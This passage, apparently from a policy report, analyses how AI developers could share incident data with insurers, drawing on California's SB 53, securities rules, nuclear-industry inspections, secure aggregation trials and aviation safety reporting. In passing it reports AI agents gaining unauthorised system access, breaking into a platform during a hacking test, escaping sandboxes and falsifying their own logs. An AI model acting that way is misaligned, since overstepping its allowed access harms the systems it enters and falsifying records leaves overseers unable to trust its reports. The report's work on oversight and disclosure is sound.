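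An insurer is more likely to get a developer's reports by asking the developer than by asking the state. SB 53 restricts what the state may release, but it doesn't stop a developer from giving its insurer a copy of its own report. An application form could ask for every incident report and internal risk summary that the developer has filed in the past three years. This would add little work for the developer because the documents already exist. For public documents, the insurer could also ask for the unredacted version, which the developer has to keep for five years.

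The wording of an underwriter's questions affects which incidents a developer has to disclose. If an underwriter had asked only about "critical safety incidents" under California law, OpenAI could probably have accurately answered "no" after the Hugging Face attack, leaving the underwriter unaware of it. OpenAI would have had to answer "yes" if asked whether any model had gained unauthorised access to a computer system, inside or outside the company.

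SB 53 may also make it harder for executives to tell insurers that they did not know about a problem. Large developers must let employees who manage these risks report concerns anonymously. They must also share the concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the concern. A director who received such a warning could hardly tell an insurer later that nobody had raised the problem, and under the UK's duty of fair presentation, the company would count as knowing about it. This partly answers the worry that directors will keep warnings out of writing to protect their insurance, because they cannot simply abolish a process the law requires.

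Published statements deserve somewhat more trust than ordinary marketing because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. An insurer that relied on a false statement could not collect the penalty, but it might be able to cite the statement in trying to rescind the policy.

SB 53 exempts the state's copy of an incident report from public records requests, but it does not create a legal privilege for the developer's copy. Someone injured in the incident could ask a court to order the developer to produce that copy. Lawyers therefore have a reason to include no more detail in the "short and plain statement" than the law requires, just as they discouraged detailed reports after cyberattacks.

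SB 813 gives developers a small incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and the developer faces a 10% chance of a $50 million judgement. If the audit cut that chance to 8%, it would save $1 million on average, twice the cost of the audit. A liability insurer that had to pay the judgement would receive most of that saving, so it could reasonably offer to share the cost of the audit.

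### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

A company that lists on a stock market must disclose important risks to investors in documents that insurers can also read. Investors can sue over material misstatements or omissions in a prospectus, which helps explain why Anthropic wrote so frankly in its filing about sandbox escapes and the limits of insurance. An underwriter can cite these disclosures when asking the company how often its models have escaped.

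Being publicly listed also limits what a company can disclose privately. Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure), a US securities rule, bars a listed company from giving important non-public information only to selected investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If the company deliberately gives them such information, it must make it public at the same time. A developer's lawyers might cite this rule to justify withholding an incident log from an insurer, particularly because many insurers are also large investors.

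Regulation FD has an exception that lets a company share the information privately with someone who owes it a duty of trust, such as its lawyer, or who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The rule therefore gives a developer little reason to refuse to show an underwriter its incident log, since the developer can do so without publishing the log if they sign a confidentiality agreement first.

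The insurer must then keep its underwriters apart from the people who manage its investments. Suppose its investment department owns $100 million of the developer's shares, and an underwriter learns of a serious incident that is not yet public. If the shares later fell by 3.6%, the average drop that Amir and colleagues found after outsiders exposed a concealed cyberattack, selling early would save the insurer $3.6 million but expose it to a charge of insider trading. Before sending anything, a developer can reasonably ask how the insurer separates the two departments, and can limit the file to named underwriters who have no role in investment decisions.

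## Nuclear plant inspections shared with insurers and the regulator

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards as well as follow government standards, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects every American nuclear plant and keeps its findings from the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, and the industry's insurer each learn some of its findings, on different terms.

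### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

One of the fullest public descriptions of INPO's inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. In a team of about 20, a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They examined maintenance, training and how staff corrected problems, and watched operators work through simulator exercises.

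INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, 40% to 50% a 2, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4. A 5 means significant operational problems and triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reveals every site's grade. Any chief executive whose plant has a 4 must then explain it to the others.

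The utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. An advisory council made up mainly of people from outside the industry reviews its work, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, but can only advise. An AI evaluator paid by the developers it assesses has a similar conflict of interest. In an interview with the American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place says the chief executives expect INPO to be demanding. They have a financial reason to want this, because each utility helps pay for accidents at the others' plants.

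### What the regulator may read

According to the National Commission, INPO reveals its assessment results only to chief executives and site managers, although it tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, described wider access. NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's written evaluations, compare them with the NRC's own findings, and make sure that the operator had reported every significant safety issue. They could not keep the evaluations or base regulatory action on them. Both accounts could be right if the National Commission meant only the grades, or if the practice had changed by 2010.

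These terms let a plant's staff speak fairly freely to INPO. If an evaluation criticised the upkeep of certain valves, the NRC could not fine the operator based on that report, but its inspector could inspect the valves. In practice, the NRC rarely followed up on specific INPO recommendations. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that the inspectors at the plants already knew about any significant problems. The NRC therefore seems to have used the evaluations mainly to check its own work.

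The public lost some information under this arrangement. When a fault at one plant might affect others, the NRC normally publishes a notice. Over two years it held back about 12 notices because INPO had already warned the operators privately. It issued about 90 a year, so it withheld roughly 6% of what it would otherwise have published. Operators' own reports of events remained public, but they did not show that the NRC thought other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already sent a warning.

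### How the insurer uses INPO's ratings

The NRC requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site so that they can afford to clean up after an accident. According to NRC guidance, only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), provides this insurance. NEIL is a mutual insurer, which means its customers own it.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that NEIL's members must join INPO, citing a 2022 dissertation by John Gudgel. Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*, sent the NRC the NEIL policy for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, for the year from April 2014. The plant paid a premium of $4,785,000 for cover of up to $1.5 billion. If INPO rated the plant category 5, the operator had to tell NEIL within seven days and pay any extra premium NEIL demanded. NEIL was obliged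 to pay claims only if the operator did both. The policy's membership clause does not mention INPO, but it incorporates NEIL's bye-laws, which could contain the requirement Trout describes.

The policy imposes no such duty for grades 1 to 4. NEIL sets its premiums from a separate manual, so better grades might also affect the price, but the policy doesn't show that they do. On this evidence, the rating serves to warn the insurer about the worst plants. An operator with a 3 can discuss its faults with INPO without having to report the grade to its insurer under this clause.

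For everyday faults, NEIL relies on its own inspections and safety standards. If a plant breaks a mandatory standard, NEIL can raise the premium or deductible, or suspend cover for the property concerned. If NEIL finds a dangerous condition, it can ask the operator to shut down the equipment and can suspend cover immediately if the operator refuses. It can also suspend cover when the NRC orders a reactor to close. Unlike a cyber insurer's customers, a nuclear operator has nowhere else to buy the cover it needs.

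NEIL's members also insure one another. After a large loss at any member's plant, NEIL could demand up to $47.85 million from South Texas, ten times the plant's premium. A separate policy for harm to the public, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, also relies on premiums that operators pay after an accident.

### Critical Mass and the Freedom of Information Act

A company that shares safety data with a federal agency has to consider whether others can get it from the agency. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on safety events at nuclear plants. INPO had based the reports on candid comments from plant employees and had given them to the NRC voluntarily,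 on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request.

Under a 1974 precedent, *National Parks v. Morton*, information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or substantially harm the provider's competitive position. Competitive harm was difficult for INPO to argue because it was a nonprofit and most of its members had no competitors. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled in April 1991, but in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991) the full court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case.

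In August 1992, the full court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the 1974 test for information that companies are required to provide. It also set a categorical rule that Exemption 4 applies to information provided voluntarily if the provider would not customarily release it to the public (summarised in ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, 1992).

In a dissent written by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, four judges would have kept the 1974 test for voluntary information too. That test required an agency to show a court that disclosure would do some damage. The majority's rule requires it to show only that the company usually keeps such information private, so a company with a habit of secrecy is better protected than one that has been open. An agency might also ask a company to volunteer information it could have demanded, knowing that the public would then have less chance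 of seeing it. The majority answered that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public.

The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the food stamp programme. Shops must supply some information to take part. Lower courts had applied the 1974 test, but six justices rejected its requirement of substantial competitive harm. They held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. They left open whether the assurance was necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, would have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

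Since *Argus Leader*, the exemption from public disclosure depends much less on whether a company volunteered its data, and may depend more on whether the agency promised confidentiality. An AI developer should therefore ask for a written assurance of confidentiality before sending a federal agency a report on a near miss. The exemption does not protect the developer's own copy in a lawsuit, and the agency can still act on what it reads unless it has agreed not to, as the NRC did with INPO's evaluations.

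### Private warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's warnings did not quickly change how managers ran Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant operated by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In December 1985, INPO found that the company's performance was still declining, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The next month, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". In June 1986, the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations that showed a pattern of operator inattention and complacency.

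On 31 March 1987, 15 months after INPO's finding, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. The NRC chairman later told a public meeting that the agency's investigators had found pervasive inattentiveness among operators on watch in the control room, and that managers had failed to correct it. According to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), the NRC issued the order after confirming information early in its own investigation. Accounts that credit INPO's rating with closing the plant therefore overstate its role, although INPO's inspectors had seen the decline before the NRC acted.

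INPO had more influence afterwards. In January 1988, it sent a severe letter to a special committee of the company's board and then asked for it to become public. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Trout, citing a history by Joseph Rees, describes what appears to be the same episode, in which INPO forced out two senior executives by showing its unheeded warnings to the board and the NRC.

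Confidentiality had let managers ignore the criticism. INPO got results when it took the criticism to their superiors, which it could do because it was free to make exceptions. An AI evaluator's contract could include a similar last resort. For example, if managers did not respond to a serious warning within 30 days, the evaluator could take it to the board, and then to the insurer and the regulator. Developers would object less to this than to routine disclosure because they could avoid escalation by responding to the warning.

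### Whether INPO made plants safer

Pate and Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the National Commission that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Both had run INPO. The National Commission was slightly more cautious, describing the results as "reportedly" significant and positive. Trout cites Gudgel and Rees, neither of whom was speaking for the industry, as finding INPO very effective.

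INPO's effect is hard to measure because every company that runs an American nuclear plant has belonged to it since the beginning, so there are no non-members for comparison. The government also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and insurers carried out inspections too. GAO found that in 1982 the NRC cut back a series of special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar ones. Any later improvement in management could have been due to INPO or to the NRC's other inspections, which numbered about 6,000 a year.

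The lack of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for INPO's effectiveness than it seems. Suppose that without INPO there would be, on average, one serious accident every 2,000 reactor-years, and that INPO halves this rate. A hundred reactors accumulate 2,000 reactor-years in 20 years. Going those 20 years without a serious accident would be quite likely either way, with a chance of about 37% without INPO and 61% with it.

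The National Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it. It cited a voluntary 2004 programme in which the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". INPO has always operated alongside NRC regulation, so its record cannot show how it would have performed alone.

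### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It considers only civilian power because comparisons with nuclear weapons have been criticized, and it concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear accident. Insurers also need to know which events count as incidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what an insurable "AI incident" is, and California's trouble in defining a reportable one suggests that such disputes are likely.

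Trout's proposal is the most relevant to sharing data. He wants leading developers to be liable, without proof of fault and up to a fixed limit, for events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The law would also require them to insure against this liability. Trout expects insurers to pool their money to cover such large risks, which would end the competition between them. They could then inspect developers, pay for safety research and share advice without losing customers to a less demanding rival. NEIL's policy supports this part of his argument because it includes powers that cyber insurers were too nervous to use. But those powers depend on compulsory insurance, and AI developers can decline a policy they find intrusive.

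Nuclear operators also had unusual reasons to cooperate. In 1979, most were local monopolies, so a utility in Texas could not win customers from a badly run plant in Pennsylvania. INPO could therefore staff a third of each inspection team with people from other utilities. An AI developer would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers study its models, because OpenAI and Anthropic already worry that independent evaluators could pass secrets to competitors.

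Shared liability helped, but it was not enough by itself. The blogger Devanney argues that it made the operators one another's insurers, and that they "belatedly" noticed this after Three Mile Island. The dates support him, since the industry founded INPO only after the accident, more than two years after the shared policy began in August 1977.

The third difference is the regulator. The NRC can close a plant, so INPO's threat to report an operator was serious. No American agency licenses AI models in this way, and California's fines for failing to report an incident are small by comparison.

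Trout replies that a shared reputation can partly substitute for shared liability. He lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation as the conditions that let the nuclear industry police itself, and suggests that policymakers could emphasise them for AI. If one developer caused a disaster, voters might turn against all AI developers. The chemical industry offers some support for this view. After the 1984 leak in Bhopal, India, chemical companies set up a safety programme called Responsible Care. The National Commission cites an analysis that credits the programme's success more to pressure from executives at leading firms than to formal penalties, even though chemical companies compete with each other.

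Whether reputation is enough depends on how a rival's accident would affect a developer. Suppose the accident would cost the developer $300 million through lost trust and stricter rules, but would also bring it $100 million of business from the rival's former customers. The developer would lose $200 million overall, so it should be willing to pay up to $2 million a year for inspections that cut the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point. A smaller accident might cost the developer $50 million and bring in the same $100 million, in which case it would profit and have no selfish reason to help prevent the accident. An AI version of INPO is therefore most plausible for catastrophes, and much less so for the ordinary errors that make up most insurance claims.

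Oil companies compete too, and the National Commission considered a similar body for them. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the body might share its evaluations of drilling projects with insurers and government regulators. That would have gone beyond INPO's practice, in which the insurer hears only about the worst grade and the regulator reads reports it may not act on. Sharing every evaluation with both would give insurers better data for pricing, but drillers would then have a reason to treat the inspectors as they treat the government.

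Even the nuclear industry may find INPO harder to sustain as new companies enter the industry. For *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, E&E News asked the start-ups in a federal reactor programme whether they would join. Oklo hoped to join INPO's programme for suppliers, while Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. AI developers are more like these start-ups than like the utilities of 1979, and a developer that stayed out of a common inspection scheme could still damage the reputation of all its members.

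## Pooling incident data without naming the company

INPO's inspectors know which nuclear plant they are grading. A company that would never let a competitor or an insurer examine its failures that closely might still add its losses to a common total if nobody could see its share. Researchers at MIT built a system, SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), to do this for cyberattacks. US aviation has pooled safety reports since the 1970s by trusting an intermediary to remove the names.

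### How companies can add up secret numbers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to one another. Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, want to know how much incidents cost them in total last year. A lost $4 million, B $1 million and C $7 million. Each company splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to that figure, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

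| In $ millions | Piece A holds | Piece B holds | Piece C holds | Secret figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss | 9 | −7 | 2 | 4 |
| B's loss | −3 | 8 | −4 | 1 |
| C's loss | 5 | −4 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum of pieces | 11 | −3 | 4 | 12 |

Each company announces only the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums, 11, −3 and 4, add up to the true total of $12 million. A has seen a −3 from B and a 5 from C, but it can't work out either company's loss from those pieces. Real systems draw the pieces from a very large range, so that nobody can infer the size of the secret figure from a single piece.

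*Reduce to the Max* (2011), which uses this kind of splitting to combine data about computer networks, assumes that every participant enters its true figure. If C entered zero, the total would be $5 million, and nobody could tell from the arithmetic that C's figure was false.

SCRAM instead computes the total using homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with numbers it cannot read. Each company encrypts its data, a central server adds up the encrypted figures, and every company must then use its own secret key to unlock the answer. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* quotes the researchers as saying that each participant protects itself by agreeing to unlock only the result. Companies had often refused to join earlier schemes because the third party that collected their data could leak it or lose it to hackers.

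### The SCRAM trials

de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *SCRAM*, introduced the system. For the first trial, seven large companies with average revenue of $24 billion supplied data on 50 security incidents, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. They stated which of nearly 200 standard security measures they had adopted, what each attack had cost over two years, and which failures had let it happen.

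Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports (network entrances that should have been closed), and managing security logs badly. Every company in the trial had said it blocked unauthorised ports, and would have answered yes on an insurer's questionnaire, but the pooled losses showed that this measure often failed.

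The trial also showed that data nobody can read is hard to correct. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one firm had put its data in the wrong format. That may be why a later paper by members of the SCRAM team counts six firms instead of seven. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* describes SCRAM as a relatively simple prototype, limited to counts and additions, but says it proved the idea feasible.

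The team then surveyed American municipalities. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) reports results for 84 respondents as of June 2022. A municipality had a 1.6% yearly chance of an incident, and an incident cost $157,688 on average, so the expected loss was about $2,523 a year.

*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes a further trial with 25 large US firms from one unnamed industry group. Each firm rated 22 of its security controls, such as staff training and backups. It also reported every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost more than $5,000, and blamed up to five failed controls for each.

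Three of the firms reported four incidents, which cost $580,000 in total. Over two and a half years, the 25 firms accumulated 62.5 company-years of experience, so the calculation is:

- **Frequency:** 4 ÷ 62.5 = 0.064 incidents per company per year.
- **Severity:** $580,000 ÷ 4 = $145,000 per incident.
- **Expected loss:** 0.064 × $145,000 = $9,280 per company per year.

Reynolds and colleagues call $9,280 the "fair price" of insurance for an average member, before the insurer's costs and profit. But this estimate is based on only four incidents. The usual 95% confidence interval for the frequency runs from about 0.017 to 0.16, so the expected loss could be anywhere from roughly $2,500 to $24,000, even if the average cost were exactly right.

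The participants had expected much larger losses, and several suggested that the firms willing to join were unusually careful. Weitzner's slides contain a possible sign of the same selection bias. Municipalities in the MIT survey scored 72 out of 100 for adopting multi-factor authentication, compared with 24 in a 2023 insurance survey. According to the slides, the two surveys used different methods, so the comparison is inconclusive.

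Reynolds and colleagues also wanted to tell each firm how its own security affected its risk. The totals showed the group's average rating and its losses, but not which firms had suffered those losses, so they assumed it was the firms with weak controls. They matched the largest loss to a firm with security 30% below average and a small one to a firm 15% above, then drew a curve through those points and the average. The curve forecasts a yearly loss of $1,732 for a firm well above the average and $49,723 for one well below it. Almost all of that difference comes from the assumption, so an insurer could not use it to justify a discount.

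### What a total gives away

Encryption hides what each company put in, but it cannot hide what people can work out from the answer. The 25-firm trial is a good example. SCRAM divided the cost of each incident equally among the controls that had failed, and Reynolds and colleagues published the total for each control:

| Failed control | Losses blamed on it |
|---|---|
| Evaluating employees' skills | $325,000 |
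| Training staff regularly | $90,000 |
| Testing backups | $75,000 |
| Storing backups offline | $75,000 |
| Multi-factor authentication | $15,000 |

If the firms followed the rule for dividing costs, no single incident cost more than $325,000, which is the limit for an incident with one failed control. If two controls failed, half the cost went to each, and the second-largest total in the table is $90,000, so the incident cost at most $180,000. The same reasoning gives limits of $225,000 for three failed controls, $300,000 for four and $75,000 for five.

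The researchers tried to work out the largest loss by subtraction, using the broad bands in which firms had reported their losses, and settled on $450,000. That could be one firm's total for two incidents, but it is too high for a single incident. They still used it to simulate single incidents, and estimated a 12% chance of a loss above $500,000. So readers could infer more about individual incidents from the published totals than the researchers noticed, and the researchers' forecast of large losses is probably too high.

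In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty used linear programming, a method of finding the highest and lowest values that fit a set of constraints, to show that SCRAM's totals did not adequately protect individual participants.

The problem is worse for frontier AI because there are so few developers. In the earlier example, A can subtract its own $4 million from the $12 million total and learn that B and C lost $8 million between them. If B has told investors that incidents cost it $1 million, A also learns that C lost $7 million. A can do this without breaking any rule or encryption. If D then joins and the total for the same year rises to $15 million, everyone learns that D lost $3 million. Extra members also provide little protection if they have no losses to report, since the total of one loss and five zeros is the one company's loss.

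Written descriptions are even harder to disguise. In July 2026, readers would have recognized OpenAI in a report that hundreds of AI agents had broken into a software platform during a hacking test, even if the report didn't name the company. Removing enough detail to hide the company's identity would also remove most of what other developers could learn from the report.

Another remedy is to add random errors to the answers. Under randomised response, each company asked whether it has had a serious incident might answer truthfully with a probability of 75% and otherwise give the opposite answer, so a "yes" doesn't prove that a company has had one. An analyst can correct for the false answers on average, but the estimate is only useful for large groups. It will typically be wrong by about 20 if 200 of 500 companies have had an incident, which is tolerable, but by about two if two of five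 have, which makes it worthless. Magrefty proposes a version adapted to small groups, and another technique that clusters similar values and publishes only a summary of each cluster. These should lose less accuracy, but five companies still can't learn much about their group without learning something about one another.

### How US aviation removes names

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, since 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can send a report to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. The form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so NASA's analysts can phone with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it without keeping a copy. They remove any other identifying details before the report enters a public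 database.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. Under the FAA's rules for the programme, a pilot who breaks a regulation inadvertently and reports it within ten days will not face a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA hears of the violation from someone else. The FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, violations that show a lack of competence, or pilots found to have committed another violation in the previous five years. The programme also excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the name attached. The promise not to penalise pilots binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

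CSIS says pilots and controllers send the system tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year that no regulator would otherwise see. But NASA warns users of the database that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 100 times and report 80 of those cases because they want the immunity, while 400 confusing radio calls produce only 40 reports. The database would contain twice as many reports of altitude errors as of confusing calls, even though the calls happened four times as often.

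The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in 2007, fills part of this gap. Airlines contribute flight recorder data and employees' safety reports. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, analyses the data under agreements that keep airlines' names out of the results and stop the FAA from using the data to punish airlines. An airline can compare its record with the combined record of the others. Because the recorders also cover ordinary flights, analysts can calculate rates. If the recorders show 60 unstable approaches to landing in 20,000 flights, the rate is 0.3%, even if no pilot reported one.

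ASRS and ASIAS, unlike SCRAM, require someone to handle readable data, but this lets an analyst correct mistakes, ask follow-up questions and look for causes. AI developers' automatic logs could serve as flight recorders, counting all the tasks that agents perform as well as the failures. The logs would need protection from the agents, some of which falsified their own records during the Hugging Face attack.

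### Proposals for AI and the exchanges that exist

CSIS's 2026 report proposes a two-track AI incident database at NIST. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, and NIST would remove their names, as NASA does with aviation safety reports. In exchange, companies would receive confidentiality and some protection from enforcement. Reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, which companies have the most reason to hide. CSIS expects the mandatory track to need a law, which could also shield the reports from lawsuits and public records requests.

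The idea has wide support. CSIS cites a July 2026 report that also recommends an anonymised, voluntary database at NIST. The report's 37 authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists the Future Society, the Center for Data Innovation and a Stanford institute among the supporters of a national database.

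CSIS's claim that the voluntary track requires no legislation seems optimistic. NASA's promise of immunity works because the FAA, which penalizes pilots, agreed to it. NIST could promise to keep names out of its database, but it could not stop the FTC, a state attorney general or an injured customer from taking action against a developer. The FAA can rule out a pilot's main fear, losing a licence, but developers also fear lawsuits, which only a legislature can limit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and another agency as one of the main decisions in designing such a system.

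CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to pool than cyberattacks, because attackers gain nothing from learning that a system invented a medical code. This holds for ordinary errors, which make up most of what an insurer of hospitals or banks would want to count. But attackers could use a method for defeating a safety filter or escaping a test environment, so the database would need a more restricted section for such methods.

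Incident counts from different companies can be combined only if the companies count the same things. The Federation of American Scientists would start with the OECD's definitions, which cover both confirmed harms and hazards that could lead to harm. In slides for NIST on the public AI Incident Database, McGregor separates accidents, attacks on AI systems, and misuse of them. He observes that misuse becomes a security incident if the developer had guardrails meant to block the request. If a criminal persuades a chatbot to write malware, one developer might therefore record misuse while another records a security incident.

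That public database does not depend on companies' cooperation. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that it added 148 incidents in the three months to July 2026. It can include only what outsiders find out about, so it is a poor source for near misses.

The closest thing to a private pool among developers is the Frontier Model Forum's exchange between Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum lists nine permitted uses for what members receive, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents, but pricing insurance is not among them. The Forum also relies more on restricting use than on anonymity, which is sensible because the six members know each other's products well.

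A larger alliance of companies that use or sell AI is drafting a system called SAFE. It would let members confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses, and would tell them which safeguards keep failing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that the alliance had more than 120 members, including Capital One, BlackRock and Visa, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A pool of this size could hide its members' identities much better than the Forum could. It would also reflect the losses of ordinary business users, but it would lack the records of several leading developers.

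Insurers also pool their data. Seven cyber insurers founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to do this, and Verisk has long collected loss records from insurers in other lines of insurance. These pools contain mostly claims, so they leave out near misses and uninsured losses. Reynolds and colleagues similarly complain that cyber insurers know what they paid but often not what an attack cost the customer.

### What an insurer could learn

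Pooled data can show an insurer how often incidents happen across a market and what they cost, as the 25-firm trial did on a small scale. An insurer entering the market could use the average expected loss as a starting price instead of guessing. A pool for AI agents would also need to include the number of tasks they perform, because otherwise the insurer could not tell whether a rise in incidents came from more incidents per task or from more tasks.

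Pooling does little about adverse selection, because an insurer cannot tell from the pooled average whether a particular applicant is safer than the others. The insurer still has to examine the applicant's own controls and incident log, although it can use the pooled data to decide which controls to ask about.

Secret addition may be more useful among insurers. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) shows how banks and funds could calculate their combined exposure to a risk, or how concentrated a market is, without revealing any firm's position. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes similar joint estimates of how much a group of institutions could lose. If three insurers have sold $300 million, $500 million and $200 million of cover to customers that depend on the same AI model, the total would show that one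 fault in the model could cost them up to $1 billion. The insurers could use that total without knowing anything about individual customers, so none would have to reveal its own.

### Free riders and competition law

A member of a pool benefits from everyone else's reports even if it files none. Suppose a pool has ten members, and each member's reports are worth $20,000 a year to every member, including the one that files them. Filing costs $50,000 in staff time and legal risk. A company that files creates $200,000 of value for the group but loses $30,000 itself, so each member prefers to read others' reports without filing its own, and the pool stays empty. The SCRAM researchers had this problem when recruiting companies. According to Help Net Security, many were interested but wanted to see the results of the first calculation before contributing their own data.

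The pool can respond by showing its results only to contributors. If all ten file, each gets information worth $200,000 for $50,000. But a member could still get the results by reporting a few harmless incidents and leaving out the serious ones. The pool could deter this by checking a random sample of each member's security alerts against its reports, much as METR and Redwood Research tested the completeness of OpenAI's transcripts. SCRAM could not run such a check on its own, because nobody can read the entries.

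ASRS has less trouble with free riders because a pilot gets a personal benefit from filing. An AI insurer could give companies a similar benefit by covering only those that join a pool, as the nuclear insurer NEIL reportedly does with INPO members. This requirement would work only if rival insurers adopted it too, or if the pooled data let the insurer charge less than its rivals.

Competition law limits what information rivals may pool. Developers that exchange counts of past incidents are unlikely to harm customers, but they could break the law by exchanging prices or release dates, or by agreeing to withdraw a product. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed the legal structure of its exchange partly to comply with antitrust law. US insurers have more freedom, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 largely exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law where states regulate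 it. The exemption does not cover boycotts or coercion, so insurers that share loss data should still decide separately what to charge and whom to cover.

US antitrust agencies once said they would not normally challenge a survey of healthcare prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each statistic, and none supplied more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so following it no longer guarantees safety from an antitrust challenge. Its conditions would still be a sensible minimum for an AI pool, because they make it harder for rivals to identify one another as well as to coordinate. The three developers in the earlier example would fail the last two conditions, since there are only three of them and C accounts for 58% of the losses.
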